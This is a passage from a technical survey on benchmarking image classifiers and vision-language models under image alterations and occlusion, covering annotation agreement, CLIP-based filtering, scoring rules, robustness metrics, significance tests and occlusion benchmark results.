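Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. $\kappa$ can also measure agreement between a person and a program. In a human audit for *VisionFoundry* (2026), which generates training images for VLMs, 109 of 140 pictures were correct and 31 were wrong. The automatic filter passed 99 of the correct pictures and one of the wrong ones. It agreed with the human judgement on 129 pictures, so $p_o$ is 0.92. The filter passed 71% of the pictures and 78% were correct, which makes $p_e$ 0.62 and $\kappa$ 0.79.

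Kappa can be misleadingly low when almost every answer is the same. If two annotators each accept 95 of 100 pictures and reject a different five, they agree on 90, but $p_e$ is 0.905, so kappa is slightly below zero. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, at 0.095 in this example, and gives 0.89. It suits a set in which nearly every image should get the same answer. Luo and colleagues report an AC1 of 0.95 for their edited images.

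### Automatic filters

People can't check hundreds of thousands of pictures, so large benchmarks use a program to check them. CLIP turns images and texts into lists of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists measures how well an image fits a text. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) used this score to compare every picture with "a photo of a [class]". They rejected pictures that scored below the 20th percentile of real ImageNet photographs of the class, so the filter would also reject a fifth of the real photographs. It kept 93% of the unaltered generated pictures but only 60% of those set "in the water".

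Some classes had no pictures left. Losing difficult classes could by itself change the accuracy, so the team scored only classes with at least five remaining pictures and calculated the baseline on those same classes.

*CNS-Bench* uses four measures of similarity. Two compare the altered picture $I_s$ with a text $p$:

$$A_{\text{text}} = \cos\big(\text{CLIP}_{\text{img}}(I_s),\ \text{CLIP}_{\text{text}}(p)\big)$$

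The text is "A picture of a [class]" for one of them and "A picture of a [class] in [style]" for the other. The remaining two compare the altered picture with the unaltered picture from the same seed:

$$A_{\text{feat}} = \cos(F_0, F_s)$$

$F_0$ and $F_s$ are the image features at slider scales 0 and $s$. They come from CLIP for one measure and, for the other, from DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions or labels. Dünkel and colleagues set each threshold so that the measure alone would remove more than 90% of the out-of-class images, and they discarded a picture when at least two of the four measures fell below their thresholds. This rule keeps a good cartoon beagle that fits "A picture of a beagle" poorly but still resembles the original dog. The team also avoided filters trained on ImageNet, since these would tend to remove the pictures that are hard for ImageNet classifiers.

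On the hand-labelled images, the combined filter removed 88% of the out-of-class images (its true positive rate) and 12% of the good ones (its false positive rate). CLIP text similarity alone removed 90% of the out-of-class images and 36% of the good ones. At these rates, in a set of 1,000 images of which 100 are out-of-class, CLIP alone would remove 90 out-of-class images and 324 good ones, while the combined filter would remove 88 and 108.

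The extra pictures lost to CLIP tend to be hard ones, because a picture that fits its class name poorly is often also hard to classify. Random losses would matter little. Suppose a classifier gets 630 of the 900 good pictures right and every out-of-class picture wrong, and that it misclassifies half of the good pictures each filter discards.

| Filter | Out-of-class images left | Good images lost | Images scored | Correct answers | Accuracy |
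|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 630 | 63% |
| CLIP alone | 10 | 324 | 586 | 468 | 80% |
| Combined | 12 | 108 | 804 | 576 | 72% |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 900 | 630 | 70% |

In this example, filtering with CLIP alone distorts the result more than not filtering at all, and makes the classifier look better than it is. In the real data, a ResNet-50's accuracy also fell less on the CLIP-filtered pictures than on the hand-checked ones, while the combined filter gave a drop close to the hand-checked one. Scoring CLIP itself requires special care, because a CLIP filter probably removes pictures that CLIP would get wrong.

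The final benchmark keeps a seed only if its pictures at all six scales are valid, which left 192,168 of 420,000 pictures. People then checked a random 300 and found that three were out-of-class. That is a good result, but the team developed the filter on only snow and cartoon style, and the benchmark also covers twelve other alterations.

A picture can also show the right class without the alteration. In the same study, people could clearly identify the intended alteration in 24% of the pictures at a scale of 1.0, 49% at 1.5 and 84% at 2.5. High accuracy at low scales therefore comes partly from pictures that are nearly ordinary.

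Automatic filters are least reliable for unusual subjects. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tested automatic scores with pairs of pictures. In one pair, the prompt specified an animal by a pond and allowed only a single small branch behind it. The correct picture showed a cockroach, and the wrong one showed a cat but broke the rule about the branch. Common scores, including CLIP similarity and VLM verdicts, often ranked the typical but wrong picture higher. A dog with a head is also more typical than a headless one, so such a score may pass pictures in which the head was not removed.

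VLMs do better when they rate one picture against a detailed description. Roy and colleagues filtered their own pictures this way, and a person disagreed with 14% of the keep-or-reject decisions in a sample of 900. But the VLMs that Luo and colleagues tested often labeled a removed part as visible, so people should confirm that a part is gone.

### Matching everyday labels to ImageNet classes

After confirming that a picture shows a clock, the tester must decide which answers count as "clock", since ImageNet has digital, wall and analog clocks. Borji accepted any answer that contained the everyday word and treated rabbit and hare as the same, which he noted overestimates accuracy. For dogs, matching on the word would wrongly accept "hot dog" and reject "beagle". A written list of accepted classes for each everyday label avoids both errors.

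With such a list $S$, the tester can accept the top answer if it is in $S$, or add up the probabilities first:

$$P(\text{dog} \mid x) = \sum_{c \in S} p(c \mid x)$$

Suppose a classifier gives a cartoon dog 12% for "beagle", 28% spread over the other 119 breeds and 20% for "comic book", which is also an ImageNet class. Its top answer, "comic book", counts as wrong. If the probabilities for all the breeds are added up, "dog" gets 40% and becomes the top answer. *LAION-C* averages the probabilities in each group instead, which suits a test in which all the answers are broad groups. Here, averaging would give "dog" only 0.3%, far less than the single class "comic book". The tester should choose the scoring rule before running any model.

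The scoring rules also need to cover pictures with several objects. Among the ImageNet images that Kisel and colleagues relabelled, 38% showed more than one of the listed classes. They accept any label that applies to the image, along with equivalent names such as "laptop" and "notebook computer". This is fair for ordinary photographs, but if a picture shows a beagle behind a picket fence, a model could score a point by answering "picket fence" without recognising the dog. Separate counts for answers that name the subject, the occluder or something else show how often the model names the fence instead of the dog.

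### Scoring answers from vision-language models

A VLM may answer "a small hound" when the class name is "beagle". Kisel and colleagues compared three ways of handling this. In the strictest, the prompt lists all 1,000 class names, and any answer not on the list counts as wrong. The second also gives the model the list, but a text encoder matches any answer outside it to the class name closest in meaning. The third gives the model no list and matches its free answer in the same way.

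| Model | List, exact match | List, closest class | No list, closest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% |

On the same images, InternVL3.5 leads LLaVA-OneVision by 21 percentage points with exact matching and trails it by 3 without a list. Comparing models is therefore only meaningful under one fixed procedure. Matching to the closest class also makes errors, and for Qwen3-VL it gave the correct class for 39% of the answers outside the list.

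The closed list is the nearest equivalent to an ordinary classifier. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) used it for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, with one attempt per image and an instruction to guess when unsure. A classifier always names a class, so without this instruction a VLM would lose points whenever it declined to answer.

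Multiple choice is simpler to score but makes the task easier. Kisel and colleagues found that accuracy on four-option questions was 10 to 15% lower when the wrong options were classes that a good classifier tends to confuse with the right one than when they were random. *ImageNet-D* gave VLMs two options, the true class and the wrong class that CLIP rated highest. MiniGPT-4 scored 72% this way, while a ResNet-101 used as an ordinary classifier scored 13% on the same pictures. The two scores can't be compared, because guessing gives 50% with two options and close to 0% in ordinary classification.

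Some answers are unreadable, for example because they break off or don't follow the requested format. Luo and colleagues repeat the question until every image has a usable answer. A tester could also count unreadable answers as errors, which measures the reliability of the whole system and not just recognition. Luo and colleagues match open answers about parts by hand, using a written rule for synonyms.

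### Measures of the loss

Let $A_0$ be the accuracy on unaltered images and $A_s$ the accuracy at severity $s$. The accuracy drop is $A_0 - A_s$, in percentage points. The relative drop divides it by the starting accuracy:

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{A_0 - A_s}{A_0}$$

*RobustFormer* (2024) reports both as one minus the drop, so that higher values are better.

Some alterations are simply harder than others, and an average over several of them will mostly reflect the hardest. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, therefore divide by the result of a fixed baseline, the early network AlexNet. Their corruption error for an alteration $c$ is the model's error rate summed over the severities and divided by AlexNet's. The relative corruption error does the same for the increase in error:

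$$\text{rCE}_c = \frac{\sum_s \left(E_{s,c} - E_0\right)}{\sum_s \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_0\right)}$$

$E_0$ is the error on unaltered images. The original formula has no brackets; *DFM-X* (2023) adds them to show that $E_0$ is subtracted at every severity. A value below 1 means the model's error rises less than the baseline's.

These measures can favour different models. In the following example there is one severity, and the baseline falls from 55% to 35%.

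| Model | Unaltered | Altered | Accuracy drop | Relative drop | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 64% | 16 points | 20% | 0.80 |
| B | 70% | 63% | 7 points | 10% | 0.35 |
| C | 40% | 34% | 6 points | 15% | 0.30 |

Model A declines the most by every measure but is still the most accurate on altered images, so it is the best choice for someone who only wants correct answers. The drops show how much each model depends on what the alteration removed, and B's are far smaller than A's. Model C has the smallest accuracy drop, but mainly because its accuracy was low to begin with, and its relative drop is larger than B's. A drop should therefore always appear next to the starting accuracy.

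The same disagreement occurs in *CNS-Bench*. ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, has a corruption error of 0.36, against 0.72 for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder. But the CLIP model has the lower relative corruption error, 0.59 against 0.69, although both models lose about 4 points of accuracy on average. Relative error divides a model's accuracy drop by AlexNet's for each alteration and then averages the ratios, so an alteration that barely affects AlexNet can dominate the result. Effective robustness, which compares a model with the trend across many models, needs results on a standard test as well.

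A failure point describes a single picture. For a classifier $f$ and a picture $X(s)$ of class $c$, Dünkel and colleagues define it as the lowest scale at which the answer is wrong:

$$s^* = \min\{\,s : f(X(s)) \neq c\,\}$$

If a classifier labels a beagle correctly at alteration strengths of 0, 0.5 and 1.0 and fails at 1.5, the failure point is 1.5, though the true limit may lie anywhere between 1.0 and 1.5. A histogram of failure points over many pictures shows whether failures build up gradually or come all at once, which an average drop in accuracy hides. Pictures that the classifier gets wrong at 0 belong in a separate count, since the alteration did not cause those errors. The failure point ignores later recoveries, such as a correct answer at 2.0.

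### Deciding whether a drop is real

A test uses a limited sample of pictures, so part of any difference may be chance. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for a single accuracy. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ pictures it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. It works well for small samples and for shares near 0 or 1. For the three out-of-class pictures among 300 in *CNS-Bench* it gives 0.3% to 2.9%, while the simpler textbook formula gives a range that starts below zero.

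Suppose a classifier sees 200 photographs of dogs and an altered copy of each.

| | Altered copy right | Altered copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 160 | 20 |
| **Original wrong** | 4 | 16 |

Accuracy falls from 90% (Wilson interval 85.1% to 93.4%) to 82% (76.1% to 86.7%). Each altered picture has its own original, with the same dog in the same pose. Comparing the two intervals ignores this pairing, so their overlap is not a good reason to attribute the drop to chance.

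The McNemar test uses the pairs. It sets aside the 176 pairs in which the classifier was right both times or wrong both times, because they show no change. If the alteration had no effect, the remaining 24 changes should go either way with equal probability, like coin tosses. With $b$ changes from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, the exact two-sided p-value is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

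when $b$ and $c$ differ. For 20 and 4 it is 0.0015, so chance is a poor explanation. The test does not give the size of the effect. A standard interval for paired shares puts the drop at 8 points, give or take 4.7.

When a filter rejects an altered picture, the original has to be removed too, because pairing requires both. The McNemar test can also compare two classifiers' accuracies on the same altered pictures, but not their drops in accuracy from the originals. To compare the drops, a tester can draw pairs at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recompute the difference between the two classifiers' drops. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the difference varies.

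VLMs may answer the same question differently each time, which adds another source of chance. Luo and colleagues ran an identical prompt twice on nine models. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, 22 answers changed in one direction and 9 in the other, which gives $p = 0.029$. With nine models and no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is up to about 37%. A drop of two or three points between single runs is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

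Related pictures also make results look more certain than they are. The 452 items in *MissingBench-Verified* come from only 175 photographs, some of them used up to ten times with different parts removed. A model that struggles with one bicycle may fail on all of that bicycle's edits, and the McNemar test would count these failures as independent evidence. Resampling whole photographs instead of single items corrects for this. Narrow error bars can also overstate certainty. *CNS-Bench* treats two models as different when their one-sigma intervals don't overlap, but such an interval covers only about 68%, so some of its reported changes in ranking may be due to chance.

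## Testing with occluded subjects

In an occlusion test, the tester has to choose how much of the beagle to hide, which part of it, and what to hide it with.

Several studies measure severity as the share of the whole image that is hidden, because this doesn't require an outline of the subject. This share can differ widely from the hidden share of the subject. If the beagle fills a third of the picture, an occluder that covers 30% of the image may hide none of the dog or 90% of it. It also matters which part of the subject is hidden.

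Covering part of the subject with a plain grey box mostly removes information. Noise, leaves or a pasted chair also add patterns, and a picket fence adds a second object with its own ImageNet label. Filling the same mask in several ways separates these effects, because the visible part of the subject stays the same.

### Early tests

The best-known early result comes from *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021), which divided each ImageNet photograph into 196 squares and blacked out a random share of them. With half the squares blacked out, DeiT-S, a small transformer, still classified 70% of the images correctly, while ResNet-50, a convolutional network of about the same size, classified 0.1% correctly. DeiT-B, a larger transformer, classified 37% correctly with 90% of the squares blacked out.

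Some details of this test favoured the transformers. The squares matched the patches into which these models divide an image, and the models did better with this alignment. Shifting the grid didn't change the overall pattern, but using much larger squares considerably reduced the difference between the two kinds of model. ResNet-50 also scored only 5.4% when the team shrank the whole photograph and put it in the corner of a black frame, so black areas disrupt it even when they hide nothing.

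Dropping patches at random does not control which part of the subject disappears, so the team also ranked patches by importance using DINO, a model whose attention tends to focus on the main object. They then removed the most or the least important patches. Half of the foreground DINO identifies can lie in a tenth of the pixels, so the share of the image hidden is a poor measure of how much useful evidence is lost.

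Black squares look little like real obstacles. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, pasted two to four animals, pieces of furniture or other objects over each of 500 vehicles. The pasted objects hid 60 to 80% of the vehicle in 77% of the pictures. The accuracy of VGG16, an older convolutional network, in choosing among five classes fell from 94.7% to 62.6%, while people scored 93.3%.

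The human figure is too high, though. People typed their answers freely, and the team excluded 5,359 of the 24,700 answers because they matched none of the five classes or more than one. Counting all of these as errors would lower human accuracy to 73% and reduce the lead over VGG16 from 31 points to 10.

Zhu and colleagues also built a model that detects parts, such as wheels and licence plates, and checks whether their positions fit a particular vehicle. It scored 67.0%. *Compositional networks* take a similar approach and add an explicit model of the occluder. In the version described in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), each position $i$ in the image gets one score for how well it fits the part expected there for class $y$, and another for how well it fits a generic occluder. The network keeps the higher of the two and adds up the results:

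$$s_y = \sum_i \max(E_{i,y},\, O_i)$$

If a fence slat covers the beagle's ear, the occluder score $O_i$ replaces a very low $E_{i,y}$, so the slat lowers the total for "beagle" only slightly. The network repeats the sum for several viewpoints of each class and uses the highest total.

Other tests vary occlusion along with other factors. DeepFashion Remixed, a 2021 set of clothing photographs, also varies viewpoint, size and zoom.

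### Real occluders

Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) report the largest comparison of models on real occlusion in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*. Their dataset, Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO), has about 88,000 images in 23 classes, such as tiger, parrot and fish. They cropped the images from video frames whose labels already recorded whether none, up to half or more than half of the object was hidden. No individual animal or object appears in both the training and the test images.

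The team compared 14 models, which combined seven architectures with different training methods. Each model was trained on ImageNet and then on unoccluded IRUO images. The table gives the accuracy of seven of these models on real occlusions. Swin, DeiT and ViT are transformers, and Mixup is a training method that blends pairs of images.

| Model | Nothing hidden | Up to 50% hidden | More than 50% hidden |
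|---|---|---|---|
| Swin with Mixup | 89.4% | 76.0% | 59.7% |
| DeiT | 86.2% | 72.9% | 57.4% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 81.1% | 66.5% | 49.6% |
| ViT | 80.0% | 65.9% | 47.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.3% | 65.1% | 46.8% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 60.9% | 43.0% |
| CompositionalNet | 66.7% | 50.8% | 32.1% |

All 14 set-ups lost between 29 and 35 points from the first column to the last, and their order barely changed. Kassaw and colleagues conclude that none of the models has a special advantage under occlusion, and that better accuracy on ordinary pictures brings better accuracy on occluded ones. However, the weaker models lost a larger share of their starting accuracy. CompositionalNet lost 52%, compared with 33% for Swin with Mixup.

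CompositionalNet's last place is surprising because it was designed for occlusion and had beaten convolutional networks in earlier work. Kassaw and colleagues suspect that the earlier test, which used only a few vehicle classes, was too simple. CompositionalNet also trails by more than 20 points on unoccluded images, which makes any benefit of its design hard to see.

IRUO's occlusions are real, so there is no unobstructed copy of each picture. A heavily hidden animal may also be further away or in a crowd, which may explain some of the drop in accuracy. In many crowds the occluder belongs to the same class as the subject, as when one cat lies in front of another. A classifier can then give the right label by recognizing the occluder, and IRUO does not mark these cases.

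Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when most of an animal is hidden, so the team used people to estimate how much. Twenty volunteers each labelled 200 images from a set of 552 that excluded small and blurred subjects. They picked the class step by step through a menu of broader categories, so they didn't have to remember all 23 class names. The team dropped the two volunteers who did worst compared with others on the same images.

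| | Nothing hidden | Up to 50% hidden | More than 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |

People lost 14.7 points and the best model lost 16.8, so most of that model's loss on these images seems to reflect missing information rather than a weakness of the model. Each column is based on only 184 images, and the 95% Wilson interval for the model's 77.2% is about 71% to 83%, which includes the human score. But the result shows that the very large human lead in the 2019 experiment doesn't hold for better models on real occlusions.

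### Artificial occluders as a substitute

Artificial occlusions are far cheaper than real ones and can be paired with the original picture. To see whether they give the same results, Kassaw and colleagues covered parts of the unoccluded IRUO images with white boxes, black boxes, noise, a zebra-print texture or pasted objects. These are the accuracies with more than half of the subject hidden:

| Model | Real | White box | Black box | Noise | Zebra print | Pasted object |
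|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin with Mixup | 59.7% | 75.8% | 78.9% | 79.3% | 75.4% | 73.1% |
| DeiT | 57.4% | 72.8% | 74.8% | 78.5% | 35.9% | 73.1% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 49.6% | 54.7% | 57.4% | 51.4% | 26.7% | 51.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 46.8% | 50.3% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% |
| ViT | 47.7% | 31.7% | 25.8% | 36.6% | 15.6% | 35.4% |

The classifiers' accuracies on artificial occlusions do not match their accuracies on real ones. Swin with Mixup scores 13 to 20 points higher on the artificial occlusions, and ViT scores 11 to 32 points lower. The occluder's appearance alone also has a large effect. DeiT scores 73% when white boxes occlude the subject and 36% when zebra print does.

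The team tested whether the models keep the same order across different kinds of occlusion. They ranked the 14 set-ups under each of six kinds and used the Friedman test to check whether the rankings agreed more than random ones would. The rankings did, with $Q = 71.0$ for light occlusion and 65.5 for heavy. Kassaw and colleagues therefore consider artificial occluders a reasonable substitute when comparing models.

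Dividing $Q$ by its maximum gives Kendall's $W$, a measure of agreement from 0 to 1. With $n$ rankings of $k$ models,

$$W = \frac{Q}{n(k-1)}$$

which is 0.91 for light occlusion and 0.84 for heavy. That is strong agreement, but five of the six rankings come from artificial occluders, and these could agree with one another without matching the real one. Comparing each artificial ranking directly with the real one is more informative. For heavy occlusion, the rank correlation is about 0.95 for black boxes, 0.92 for white boxes, 0.86 for noise, 0.81 for pasted objects and 0.63 for zebra print. Pasted objects look more realistic than boxes, yet boxes reproduced the real ranking better.

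Artificial occluders can still misrank individual models. ViT came eighth of 14 on light real occlusion and last under every artificial occluder. DeiT has almost the same architecture but was trained with much heavier image augmentation, and the lighter boxes hardly affected it. A tester who uses artificial occluders should therefore try several kinds, and treat a model's rank as uncertain if it changes sharply between them.

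### Fences, rain and other scattered occluders

A wall and a chain-link fence can hide the same share of a dog, but the fence leaves small pieces visible everywhere. Kassaw and colleagues call occluders like the fence diffuse. They compared solid grey boxes with grey grids and slanting lines, and had new volunteers label some of the pictures. Swin's accuracy stayed close to that of humans even when boxes hid most of the subject, but was clearly lower than theirs with grids and lines. At the highest severity, the difference between solid and diffuse occluders was about 9 points. This figure is rough because the volunteers saw only about 250 pictures, spread over several occluders and severities.

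The team then covered a fixed share of each picture with evenly spaced squares, from 1 to 16 pixels wide. Squares of up to 4 pixels widened the gap between Swin and people more than squares of 8 or 16 did.

Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, found the same pattern with models of the CLIP type and 18 kinds of military vehicle. They hid from 0 to 100% of the image in steps of 5% and summarised each accuracy curve in one number, the normalised area under the curve. If $A_i$ is the accuracy at step $i$ and there are $n = 20$ steps, this is

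$$\text{NAUC} = \frac{1}{A_0}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{A_i + A_{i+1}}{2}$$

A score of 100% would mean that occlusion had no effect, which is impossible because the last step hides the whole image. One recent transformer scored about 61% when the occluders were tiny grey dots or streaks representing snow and rain, and 77 to 81% when they were bars, larger squares or a cover sliding across the image. With 80% of the image hidden, its accuracy fell by 21.6 points for bars and 60.2 points for rain.

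Scattered occluders also affect convolutional models and transformers differently. Two of the original CLIP models, one of each kind, had the same accuracy of 34.8% on unaltered pictures. Under the dots, the convolutional model's normalised area was 38.2% and the transformer's was 60.0%. Under the sliding cover, the areas were 72.2% and 74.8%. This fits the finding of Naseer and colleagues that the transformers' advantage shrinks as the hidden blocks get larger.

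Kassaw and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the way transformers divide an image into patches. A large occluder covers some patches completely and leaves others clean, so the model can ignore the covered ones. Dots or wires narrower than a patch partly cover almost every patch. In their attention maps, the transformer attended strongly to the visible parts of a person behind large squares, but much less to those behind small ones. Convolutional networks don't use patches and do even worse, so patches can't be the whole explanation. Thin occluders also add edges all over the subject, which probably disturb the small filters of a convolutional network in a similar way.

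### How occluders cause errors

An occluder can mislead a classifier by adding features of its own. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a cat in front of a car, which activates the units that respond to fur, whereas a plain mask activates few units. They tested a network designed to restore the missing activity from stored examples of complete objects. This step raised accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8% on objects behind a plain mask, but lowered it from 48.6% to 46.0% on vehicles behind real objects, possibly because the activity caused by the occluders made it harder to find the right stored example.

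*OASIC* (Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt, 2026) provides more direct evidence by filling identical masks with grey, smoke, leaves or rubble. The classifier had to identify car models and was trained only on unoccluded images. It performed worst when the masks contained leaves or rubble, although the same parts of the car were visible in every version. Its attention stayed on the car when the mask was grey but often moved to the occluder when the mask was textured.

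Another explanation is that classifiers rely on a few telling details, such as a dog's face, and fail when these are hidden. If so, they should improve when training forces them to use other evidence. *Now You See Me* (Gunasekaran and Jaiman, 2023) tested classifiers on pictures of cars with a third of each car covered by noise. A network trained on whole cars identified 45.7% of them correctly, while the same kind of network trained on covered cars identified 72.9%. The visible two thirds therefore contained enough evidence to identify many more cars than the first network did. But the second network may also have learned to ignore noise, so the experiment does not show how much each explanation contributes.

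Classifiers may also lack the human habit of completing a partly hidden shape. That habit may have helped the people in Tang and colleagues' experiment when the occluding surface was visible. Naseer and colleagues found that DeiT models keep much of their accuracy on pictures with shuffled patches. Such a model seems to use local evidence without reconstructing the whole, which works well as long as enough typical pieces remain visible.

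Generative models can now fill in the hidden part of an object before the image goes to a classifier. *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion* (2026) tests such methods partly by whether the completed object is recognisable. Existing methods performed poorly on heavily hidden objects, which are the ones a classifier would most need completed.

The effect of an occluder that has its own label is harder to judge from these studies. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the animals and furniture were not among the five possible answers, so no network could label the occluder. With the full ImageNet list, a tester could cover part of a beagle with a bucket, which is an ImageNet class, and then with the same bucket with its pixels scrambled in small blocks. Both versions hide the same part of the dog and have similar colours. If the intact bucket causes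 more errors, and most of the extra errors are "bucket", the network is labelling the occluder instead of the dog. A picket fence is likely to be especially hard because it has a label and is also a scattered occluder.

### Training with occluded images

Gunasekaran and Jaiman trained ResNet-101 on pictures of 177 models of car, with a patch of noise covering 0, 13, 23 or 33% of each picture. They also tested some of the networks at other levels of occlusion.

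| Hidden in training | Tested at 0% | Tested at 13% | Tested at 23% | Tested at 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.4% | 77.8% | 62.9% | 45.7% |
| 13% | 89.6% | 85.6% | 80.1% | 70.6% |
| 23% | 88.8% | not reported | 81.9% | not reported |
| 33% | not reported | not reported | not reported | 72.9% |

Training with small patches brought most of the benefit at higher severities and did not hurt performance on whole cars, but the range of severities was narrow. Gijzen and colleagues covered up to 90% of the image. They found that a network trained on severities from 0 to some maximum did best on test images near that maximum, so no single network was best at every severity. Their system estimates how much of a picture is hidden, paints the occluder grey and picks the network trained for that severity. Averaged over all severities, it beat a network trained on leafy occluders by 18.5 points.

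The two studies seem to disagree about how much the kind of occluder matters. Gunasekaran and Jaiman saw little difference between noise, a constant colour and pasted images, while Gijzen and colleagues saw a large one. But Gunasekaran and Jaiman used patches over 13% of the picture, and their networks had apparently trained on the same kind of patch. Gijzen and colleagues used much higher severities and a network that had not been trained with occluders. Training on a kind of occluder probably makes a network much less likely to be misled by it.

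It is less clear how far training with one type of occluder helps with another. *Learning Robust Object Recognition Using Composed Scenes from Generative Models* (2017) reports some transfer between types, perhaps because they share certain properties. In *End2End Occluded Face Recognition by Masking Corrupted Features* (2021), a face recogniser trained on three of nine occluders, such as a book, a cup and an eye mask, lost almost no accuracy on the other six. That system learns to discard features from the occluded area, and some of the unfamiliar occluders were also smaller.

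The IRUO results suggest that testing such training only on artificial occluders can be misleading. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, raised ResNeXt-50's accuracy from 26.7% to 48.4% on subjects behind heavy zebra print, but lowered it from 49.6% to 48.0% under heavy real occlusion. *MixPro* (2023), a related mixing method for transformers, improved DeiT-S at every level of patch dropping, but patch dropping is also an artificial occlusion.

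Ordinary test sets can also hide the benefit of occlusion training. *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification* (2019) suggests that it often fails to raise test scores because the test images contain no occlusions. Putting several versions of each image into the same training batch did produce consistent gains for ResNet-50.

Training on clear pictures of a new task can have the opposite effect. Van Woerden and colleagues fitted a new final layer to a CLIP-type model, using 16 photographs of each vehicle. Accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 55.6% to 88.0%, while the normalised area under grey snow fell from 54.0% to 36.0%. They describe this as a loss of robustness, but the average accuracy over all amounts of snow, which is the area multiplied by the starting accuracy, was about 30% before and 32% after. The normalised area fell because accuracy on clear pictures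 rose by 32 points and almost none of that gain carried over to pictures with snow.

### Noticing that something is hidden

The tests so far measured whether a model can name an occluded subject. In August 2025, *Beyond the Visible* introduced O-Bench, a benchmark that tests VLMs on the occlusion itself. This is a separate ability, since a model can name a dog behind a fence without recognizing that part of the dog is hidden, or notice that a cushion hides most of an animal without knowing which animal it is.

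Its pictures are made from photographs in which the target is fully visible, so the correct answers about the part that is later hidden are known. GPT-4o suggested an object that could plausibly appear in the scene, and an image generator drew it on a transparent background. A program pasted the object in at ten random sizes and positions, and GPT-4o chose the most natural result. People kept 1,365 of 40,000 such pictures, discarding any in which the target had become unrecognisable. The 4,588 multiple-choice questions fall into five tasks. The table shows results for two of the 22 models and for three volunteers, who each answered 500 questions.

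| Task | Guessing | Claude 4 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this object partly behind that one? | 50% | 72.2% | 84.5% | 97.0% |
| Is this object partly occluded? | 50% | 51.4% | 76.7% | 96.7% |
| Which description fits the complete object? | 25% | 60.1% | 66.3% | 91.3% |
| Reasoning about the complete object, such as counting a truck's tyres | 25% | 41.8% | 51.1% | 84.0% |
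| What share of the object is hidden? | 25% | 30.4% | 32.5% | 79.0% |
| Average | 35% | 51.2% | 62.2% | 89.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the 22 models, and the weakest averaged 33.0%. When asked whether an object was partly occluded, most models tended to answer "no" and missed more than half of the real occlusions. Average accuracy on descriptions of the complete object fell from 57.3% when less than a fifth of it was hidden to 36.8% when two fifths or more was hidden. Estimating the hidden share was the hardest task, with average results barely above guessing. Letting three of the models reason before answering added about 5 points to their overall scores, while the largest version of InternVL3 did no better than the second largest.

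These scores are not evidence that the models fail to recognise occluded subjects. A typical question is whether "the bottle" is partially occluded, which already names the subject. A model that answers "no" may have recognised the bottle from its visible half and mistaken that half for the whole bottle.

Newer models do much better on a related task. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs Have Human-Like Spatial Commonsense?*, put a black rectangle on photographs of groups of objects, such as a ring of chairs, and asked models and people whether the rectangle covered at least one of the objects. (An MLLM, or multimodal large language model, is another name for a VLM.) GPT-5.6-Terra scored 94.3%, averaged over pictures where the answer was yes and those where it was no. People scored 99.4%, and seven open models scored between 56% and 88%.

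Here the models leaned towards "yes". On average, the eight models reported a hidden object in 39% of the pictures where the rectangle covered only background, and missed 6% of the hidden objects. On blank pictures with only a rectangle, two of the three models tested never answered "yes", and the third did so 11% of the time. The visible objects therefore seem to cause most of the false alarms. This doesn't contradict the O-Bench result, because a black rectangle is obvious and the model only has to judge what lies behind it.

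Neither benchmark shows whether a model that overlooks the fence is also more likely to misidentify the dog. A tester could find out by asking, for each picture, what the subject is and whether anything is in front of it. The tester should ask the two questions in separate conversations, because asking about an obstacle hints that there is one.

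## Testing with missing parts

A photograph of a bicycle without its front wheel can test whether a classifier still recognises the bicycle, or whether it detects that the wheel is missing. Removing the wheel should leave the classifier's output unchanged in the first test but change it in the second.

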